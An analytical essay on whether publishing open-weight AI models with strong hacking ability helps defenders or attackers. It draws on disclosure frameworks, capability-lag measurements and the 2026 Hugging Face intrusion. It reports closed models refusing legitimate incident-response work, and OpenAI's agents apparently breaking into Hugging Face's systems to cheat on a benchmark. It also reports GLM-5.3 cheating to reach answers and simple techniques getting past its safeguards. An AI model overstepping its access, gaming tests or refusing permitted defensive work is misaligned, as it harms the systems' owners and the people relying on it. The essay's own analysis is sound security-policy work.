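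The Grover team acted more cautiously than its conclusion suggested. It published the smaller versions, but at first shared the largest only with more than 30 research teams whose applications it had checked. It released that version to everyone some months later. Zellers disliked this arrangement because it took time and his group had made up the rules alone. He wanted the research community to agree on rules that would discourage people from releasing an attack before a defence was ready.

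### Why the software analogy may fail

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a list of questions to consider before publishing any piece of knowledge. For attackers, the questions are whether they could discover it themselves, whether they share what they know, and whether they can use it without much further work. For defenders, the questions are whether they would have learned it anyway, how many people will work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread.

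The answers to these questions favor publishing software flaws. Someone else can often find the same flaw, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The answers weigh against publishing plans for a uranium centrifuge, because the plans help a country build a bomb and are no use for building a shelter.

They expected disclosure to help defenders less in AI than in software, because so much AI misuse exploits the way people deal with one another. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The scam relied on people recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would want to. A detector might catch the fake, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms.

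Under their framework, a release most helps adversaries in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are able enough to use what they download but not to do the work themselves. Releasing weights widens this zone mainly by adding people who have the skill to run a model but not the money to train one. Even if a developer is right that foreign intelligence services will have the ability anyway, the release may still give it to many criminals who would otherwise lack it.

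They think a researcher should disregard the fact that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead what decision she would want the whole field to make. This goes against the way most people now defend a release. If ten developers each publish because the other nine will, all ten are responsible for the result but none feels responsible. But no developer decides for the field. An American company that holds back cannot make a Chinese one do the same, and may achieve nothing except losing customers. A reasonable compromise is to take other people's releases into account when they are close to certain, and to be suspicious of anyone who merely asserts that they are.

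Shevlane and Dafoe called their conclusion tentative. They supported it with reasoning and examples but had no data on how much misuse any publication had caused. When they wrote, the models at issue produced fake reviews. The models people argue about most in 2026 find flaws in software, and Shevlane and Dafoe said that disclosure tends to favour defence in that field.

Releasing a model's weights is only partly like reporting a vulnerability. A researcher who reports a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker about one problem, with one solution, before making it public. Publishing a model lets anyone find an unknown number of vulnerabilities in the products of companies that have had no notice. Programmers can patch each flaw the model finds, but they can't patch the model itself, and someone who downloads it may fine-tune it to find flaws that the original missed.

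### The positions in 2026

The dispute became a matter of national policy in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's site. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

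Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and independence from suppliers. On security, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that more teams will find and fix more flaws. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

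This covers the first two premises, but the signatories give no reason to think that defenders will finish before attackers start, and they don't estimate how much misuse the copies would add. The security case for release depends on such estimates, though an open letter is hardly the place for them. A closed service could also provide access to comparable models. Three days later, Nvidia went further and launched an alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

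Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, is milder than some accounts suggest. He opposes banning open weights as a category and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He says that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the reverse, because models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence takes years even in the best case.

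Amodei says that tests before release should settle such questions, but they can settle them only in part. Tests can measure whether a model finds vulnerabilities or gives useful help with a virus. The third and fourth premises depend on how long hospitals take to install patches and how many gangs will download the files, which tests cannot measure.

Both camps have money at stake, and their interests are roughly balanced, so those interests don't help decide who is right. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the big technology companies behind the letter have business interests in open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to them. It also cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. Axios' *OpenAI and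 Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit when open ones are scrutinized.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, makes a more detailed case for defenders than the letter does. In his 1 July post *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before anyone else sees it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from a better tool, because they are losing and have every reason to adopt it, while it would change little for skilled attackers, who can already break into any organisation they like. AI that helps with phishing and other deception has been widely available for several years, and he sees no sign that it has transformed crime.

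This is good evidence against panic, but it isn't an early-warning argument for publishing weights. Saxe wants defenders to have wide access to the best closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse, since attackers will avoid monitored services. He accepts that open weights can give attackers more ability to act unobserved, and that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its refusals and fine-tuning it for attack. He still wants American companies to release stronger open models, because he thinks it more dangerous for the democracies' computers to depend on models under Chinese influence. Someone who doubts that danger could accept everything he says about defenders and still favor keeping the weights private.

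His remark about skilled attackers also leaves out people in the Goldilocks zone, for whom a better tool may make a big difference. For several of the weaknesses he wants fixed, such as admin pages open to the internet and logins without two-factor authentication, defenders need staff and money more than a warning.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, cites what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into his company. CBS News reported that staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff then turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The episode shows that a defender can need a model that won't refuse. But Hugging Face has unusual expertise, and the model helped after the break-in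 had already happened.

Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. The lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to a gang, which wouldn't need to strip its safeguards first.

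The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* answers the letter with the general claim that the offence-defence balance favours attackers. That claim needs evidence as much as the signatories' opposite claim does. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of software with centrifuges suggests that neither claim is true everywhere.

### A worked example

A small invented example shows how the premises interact. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real model.

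Suppose a developer has a closed model with a new hacking ability. Defenders need 6 months to protect their systems if they have the model, and 9 months if they only know that the ability exists. Attackers need half a month to prepare once they have it. If the developer keeps the weights private, attackers develop the same ability themselves after 5 months. Exposure is the period when attacks succeed, from when attackers start until defenders finish protecting their systems.

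The developer can publish the weights, announce the ability without giving anyone access, make a restricted release, or stay silent. A restricted release gives chosen defenders access to the model, while everyone else hears only the announcement. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which The Next Web describes as early access for vetted organisations, is an example. If the developer stays silent, defenders notice two months after attacks begin and then need their full nine months.

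| Choice | Defenders finish (month) | Attackers start (month) | Exposure (months) | Exposure if attackers have the ability from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Announcement without access | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Restricted release: those admitted | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Restricted release: everyone else | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Silence | 16.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 11 |

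Publishing the weights halves the exposure compared with silence, but adds two months compared with an announcement alone. The model saves defenders three months, but publishing it lets attackers start five months earlier. People who defend a release often compare it with silence, perhaps because that comparison favors publishing.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let M be the time defenders need with the model, N the time they need without it, a the attackers' preparation time, and L the delay before attackers get the ability on their own. Public release leaves an exposure of M − a, and an announcement leaves N − (L + a). Public release is better when

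M − a < N − L − a, which simplifies to L < N − M.

The attackers' preparation time doesn't affect whether public release is better than an announcement. Public release is better only when the adversaries' delay is shorter than the time the model saves defenders, which is 3 months here. If the delay were 1 month, an announcement would leave defenders exposed for 7.5 months, and public release would shorten that by 2 months.

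The early-warning argument is strongest when the delay is zero, meaning attackers already have the ability. Public release is then at least as good as every other choice, as the last column shows. It is as good as restricted release for the defenders the developer would have admitted, and better for everyone else.

For any longer delay, restricted release is better than publication for the defenders admitted. Whether it is better overall depends on how many are admitted. If they run half of the systems that need protection, the average exposure is 7 months minus the delay, which is shorter than under publication if the delay exceeds a month and a half.

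The rule assumes that attackers get the ability privately, by theft or by training their own model. People often claim instead that another developer will publish a similar model in a few months, which would give it to defenders too. Suppose an announcement is made at the start and the other developer publishes at month 5. Defenders have done five ninths of the work by then. The whole job would take 6 months with the model, so the remaining four ninths takes about 2.7 months. Defenders finish at month 7.7, and the exposure is 2.2 months. With these numbers, an early announcement beats immediate publication for any delay, because defenders use the wait to get ahead. Expecting another developer to publish is therefore a much weaker reason to publish now than expecting attackers to get the ability secretly, though people tend to treat the two as the same.

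A developer determined to publish can also use this by announcing the release first. Z.ai did so in August 2026, when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In the example, two weeks' notice would shorten the exposure by a third of a month.

The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the number of attackers. Suppose that 5 groups could get the ability on their own after 5 months, and that 200 groups, including those 5, could use published weights. After an announcement, defenders would face 5 groups for 3.5 months, or 17.5 group-months of attacks. After a public release, they would face 200 groups for 5.5 months, or 1,100 group-months. Even if the 5 groups had the ability from the start, the announcement would lead to only 42.5 group-months. The result for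 zero delay holds only if nearly everyone who would use the weights to attack already has the ability. But this calculation treats all groups as equally harmful, and one government's hackers might do more damage in a month than a hundred small gangs.

Defenders don't all finish on the same day either. A large bank may be safe within weeks, while a small clinic may still be running the old software when attackers move on to a better model. The example also assumes that defenders start work as soon as they hear the news, which makes announcements look more useful than they would be if people ignored them. Finally, it assumes that defenders can finish at all, but defending against an engineered virus might require a vaccine that nobody knows how to make.

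## Would adversaries get the ability anyway?

A developer who says that attackers will soon have an ability anyway is comparing what happens if it publishes the weights with what happens if it doesn't. The difference in danger is the marginal risk, the risk that the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If criminals would get an equally good model next week, for example, the release adds only a week of misuse.

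### What to compare a release with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complained that studies of open-weight models often left this comparison out. A study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous microbes, for example, without checking whether a web search gives the same information. They proposed that anyone who assesses a release should answer six questions:

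1. What is the threat, who would carry it out, and with what resources?
2. How much harm of this kind would happen without open models?
3. What defences exist already?
4. What do open models add to the harm, given those defences?
5. How easily could defenders adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the answer assume?

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded only that none of the six could establish an added risk by itself, not that the studies were wrong.

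An assessor's answer depends on whether they compare a release with older tools or with the same model behind a monitored service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service is safe, because its staff can't easily tell a defender looking for flaws from a criminal.

They applied the questions to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had free tools for finding flaws and the team knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to do it. But they made that judgment in February 2024, when Llama 2 was current. They also made two assumptions that are now disputed: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

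The marginal risk also depends on the developer's place in the field, so "adversaries would get it anyway" is a poor defence for the company in the lead and a good one for a company near the back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it called the first able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Publishing the weights would have given adversaries something they could not get elsewhere. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, closed models could already do similar things, so the release mainly added a version without filters, monitoring or account bans. Releasing a model that only equals one anybody can already download adds almost no risk.

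### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Several organisations have measured the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. The most detailed cyber study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

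AISI also tested models in simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

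CAISI, the American testing centre, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one scale for cyber ability and another for overall ability. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a general ability index and a separate cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the cyber result for GLM-5.3 in *The Epoch Brief*.

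| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models as of April 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
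| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |

In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed by AISI's measure. Epoch AI's general estimate, however, has risen slightly from 3 months.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people count it differently. AISI counts the months between releases, so GLM-5.2, released in June, is four months behind Opus 4.6, released in February. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag is six to seven months if counted to October, when Epoch published the figure, but four to five months if counted to GLM-5.3's release in August, as AISI would do.

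The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds an exploit for a flaw that is already known. Finding flaws is a different skill, and the gap there may be smaller. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. Easy tests also hide differences, because two models that both score nearly 100% look equal. Some scores on the index rest on only a few tests, and AISI's narrow set has only eight tasks at expert level. I would not read much into a difference of a month or two. It isn't clear whether open models lag more in cyber or in general, since CAISI's and Epoch's figures point in opposite directions.

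A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability, because closed models don't improve at a steady pace. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a plausible range of 3 to 13. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, where models try to build attacks on the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, it earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch's index. If that difference is real, no open model had matched Mythos Preview more than six months after its announcement. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that models with similar abilities have now arrived.

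These measurements support the first premise less than people suppose, because they depend on when developers chose to publish as well as when they had the ability. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the lag for anyone who depends on downloads would grow every month. A developer who cites the lag to justify releasing weights is therefore citing something that such releases partly determine. The lag also measures the wait for another public release, which is a weaker reason to publish now than an adversary's secret progress would be.

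### Why equal scores don't mean equal danger

AISI's simulated attacks start with the intruder already inside a network that has no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. A model that matches another in these tests may do worse when defenders are trying to remove it from the network.

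A model can score misleadingly well on a public benchmark if its training data included the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own private software benchmark and found it well below the older Opus 4.6. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached some of its correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That makes its score a less reliable measure of skill, though an attacker won't mind if the model breaks the rules.

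Other differences make the open model more useful to a criminal than its score suggests. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards before measuring their abilities, which the public can't do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

A working exploit is only one part of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a Firefox flaw that lets a malicious website copy files from a visitor's computer. The attacker has to build the website, get people to visit it, and then make money from what he steals without being caught. The weights help with some of this work but don't do all of it.

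Large models also need computing power and tooling, and neither comes with the weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and CAISI ran even the compressed 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors. The user also needs a harness, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger lies in the whole system of model, harness and tools. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, but this claim fits the other evidence. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million.

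A gang could afford the computing, though. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full attempt on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) needed only about $1,000 of computing to have GLM-5.3 build a Firefox attack of the kind Lambert describes. The team had expertise that many criminals lack, but harnesses are software, so others can copy a good one once someone publishes it.

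### Four ways to get the ability without this release

Adversaries who don't get a model from one developer have other options, and each suits different people.

Another developer may publish an equally capable model. This helps the widest range of adversaries, including small gangs and individuals who could never train or steal one. They only have to wait, and the measurements above are estimates of how long.

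Someone may steal the weights of a closed model. The most likely thieves are intelligence services and employees with access, because leading developers guard their weights and most criminals have easier targets. A spy agency would probably keep the weights to itself, and public release would help defenders most in that case. A leak, by contrast, makes the weights available to everyone. In March 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but copies soon spread beyond them.

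Lambert first wrote that if the weights of Mythos Preview had got out in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with existing risks accelerating rather than jumping suddenly. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month or so after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Comparing GLM-5.3's release with an April leak is imperfect because by August, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to fix software for more than four months. Criminals who got Mythos Preview in April would have had it before that work was done.

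Adversaries can also misuse a closed service. Anthropic reported in 2025 that spies had used its Claude model to run a large espionage campaign with little human involvement. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups that trick commercial chatbots into helping them plan attacks. This works for people who can disguise their purpose and don't mind losing accounts. It is getting harder, at least by Anthropic's account. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and a patient attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, a criminal who has to keep finding new ways around safeguards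 is worse off than one whose model never refuses.

Finally, a government can train its own model or get one from a company it controls. Unlike a gang, a large state can afford the training. Booz Allen says suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. It doesn't say which model they used, so the case doesn't show whether they needed a public one.

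The first premise is therefore most plausible for the major powers and least plausible for the moderately skilled criminals in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. For a ransomware gang attacking a hospital, the realistic alternatives are a closed service that may ban it or a model that another developer publishes. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether another developer will publish one.

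### "Someone else will release it"

Every developer can say that adversaries would get the ability anyway, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted each to ask what the whole field should do. A subtler problem arises when each release goes only slightly further than the last. Suppose that five developers publish models over a year, and that each model lets attackers break into another 2% of the world's servers. Each developer compares its model with the best one already public and finds an added risk of 2%, which looks tolerable. By the end of the year attackers can break into an additional 10% of servers, a total that no developer assessed or decided to accept.

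Kapoor and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Their second question is about how much harm would occur in a world without open models, so previous releases don't become part of the baseline. But their framework covers only risks, not how to weigh them against benefits. They also acknowledge that it can't make developers coordinate. Even an assessor who applied it perfectly to each model couldn't control the total risk from all of them.

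People who favour release have a good reply when an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private would then protect nobody and deprive defenders of a second tool.

That reply works for models that others have already published. It is much weaker for models they are expected to publish, because a forecast can be wrong and can help bring about what it predicts. If every developer publishes whatever it expects others to match soon, the most dangerous ability available for download keeps rising, whereas it would stay where it is if they published only what others had already matched in public. Moonshot has its own rule against extending the cyber frontier.

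The other good reply is that risks don't simply add up, because defenders keep working between releases. In the example, if they secure 2% of servers after each release, attackers can never break into more than 2% at once. If they secure only 1%, that share reaches 6% with the fifth release.

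## Do defenders need the weights, or would restricted access do?

Defenders get more done between releases if they have good tools, and people who favour open weights say publishing a model provides those tools. A developer can also help defenders by publishing test results, selling access through a monitored service, or giving chosen defenders access to a restricted release. Publishing the weights adds to these options only if it lets defenders learn or do something they otherwise couldn't.

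### What each kind of access allows

Defenders can learn what a model can do from a published evaluation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the restricted release of Mythos Preview, cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A hospital's computer manager could show that result to her board when she asks for money to replace old servers, but she couldn't learn from it which of those servers the model could break into. Researchers also hold back the details that would help attackers most. By convention they wait 90 days after finding a vulnerability before they publish it, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner.

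With an account on a monitored service, the manager can ask a model to check her systems. The provider can see her requests and may refuse some. A restricted release may give vetted defenders a more capable model, fewer refusals, or both, but they still use it through a service.

| What the defender wants to do | Monitored service | Restricted release | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search its own code for flaws | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes |
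| Analyse real attack code | Often refused | Usually | Yes, if necessary after removing refusals |
| Keep its data on its own machines | No | No | Yes |
| Work without an internet connection | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model freely | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the model if the developer or a government objects | No | No | Yes |

Many defenders can manage with restricted access. A software company that wants to check its code before a launch can use a hosted model. But an electricity company may keep its control systems off the internet, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to an outside firm, so they may need a model they can run on their own computers. Cisco also needed Llama's weights to train its security model.

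### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that some defenders need weights comes from Hugging Face. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let the agents run their own commands on one of the company's machines. They collected credentials (passwords and digital keys) there and used them to move into several internal groups of servers. The security newsletter tl;dr sec says they had full administrator control of more than one group in under 13 hours.

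Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores them on finding and exploiting software flaws. Hugging Face later published a timeline of the attack, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Hugging Face believes the agents worked out that it might host the benchmark's solutions and broke in to cheat.

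Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruders had done. They wanted AI agents to read the log, put the events in order, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's later account names Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated analyzing how an exploit works the same as launching one. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's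 models would also have refused. The July disclosure mentions "providers" in the plural, but tl;dr sec noticed that the later account doesn't mention refusals by OpenAI's models.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. They finished the work in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company. Their copy was a derivative that Nvidia had compressed to run on less memory.

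Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, goes well beyond this in claiming that such systems can fend off millions of attacks. Papadatos of SaferAI called that claim overstated and also says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. The incident supports his view that the claim is overstated. Staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, not to stop it. They ended the intrusion by closing the two flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. noze adds that the monitoring system had failed to raise the priority of its alerts, so nobody understood the attack's full extent while it was under way. Better alerting might have helped staff stop it sooner, and that doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are public.

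Hugging Face made a weaker claim than its chief executive. The company said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. A commenter on the disclosure noted that Hugging Face had processors to spare and asked what smaller organisations were supposed to do. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop AI computers. Even if that is right, a clinic or charity would still need someone who could set up the computers and knew what to ask the model.

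Other defenders have run into the same refusals. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the editor writes that his team recently had a similar experience. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after American closed models refused the work. He added that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. But OpenAI or Anthropic could address his complaint about refusals by making their closed models refuse less.

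### Would verified access have been enough?

Both companies already had a way to do that for selected customers. In May 2026 Anthropic described its Cyber Verification Program, which switches off certain safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate purpose. OpenAI had a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which defenders who prove their identity meet fewer refusals. Hugging Face didn't say in its July disclosure whether it belonged to either scheme or had tried to join one.

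Membership would probably have solved much of the refusal problem, but perhaps not all of it, because Anthropic's examples of permitted work were vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to test it), and Hugging Face was investigating a real attack. A few weeks later, OpenAI filled this gap with Daybreak Blue, a new level of access that adjusts the safeguards on its general models for defensive work (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). Tarre lists incident response among the legitimate jobs that standard protections can block.

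A defender would have to arrange restricted access in advance rather than apply while intruders are spreading through its servers. But choosing an open-weight model, testing it and finding machines to run it on also takes preparation, and a firm that fails to prepare for one may well fail to prepare for the other. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because running models is its business.

Even with verified access, the data would have left Hugging Face. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it said it would retain their traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised no retention, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). The risk from the stolen credentials would have been brief, because Hugging Face was replacing them, but an attack log can also reveal how a company's network is arranged and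 where it is weak. Hugging Face also didn't know that its attackers were OpenAI's agents, so it could have sent the evidence to OpenAI by using its service to analyze the log.

So the incident shows a real need for weights, but not for the weights of a new and more dangerous model. GLM-5.2 was already public, and it lagged the best closed models by several months on cyber tasks. Hugging Face needed a model that could read code and commands well, would not refuse, and ran on its own servers. Amodei could accept most of this, since he supports open models that lack dangerous abilities. The difficulty for his position is that reading an exploit and writing one draw on much of the same knowledge, so a model that is very good at analysing attacks is unlikely to be harmless.

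### What the restricted programmes have found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) names Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic said that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in important software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

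None of this required the weights, and these organisations write much of the software that everyone else runs. But the totals come from Anthropic, which did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's separate search of open-source software because the company publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

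| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, most of which had not been reported to a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 94% as real. The share patched could look too low, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without that review and may include false alarms, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, whether or not anyone has installed it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reports in November would have been higher if the company had not removed many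 duplicates.

The vulnerabilities are also less severe than the early announcements suggested. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Reviewers assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with the severity rating for 62% of them.

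There are now too few people to check reports and write patches, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Publishing the weights would let more people search for flaws, which could lengthen the queue. It would help more if the code's owners did the searching. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. Anthropic doesn't say how serious the vulnerabilities were, but the result supports the wide, monitored access that Saxe recommends.

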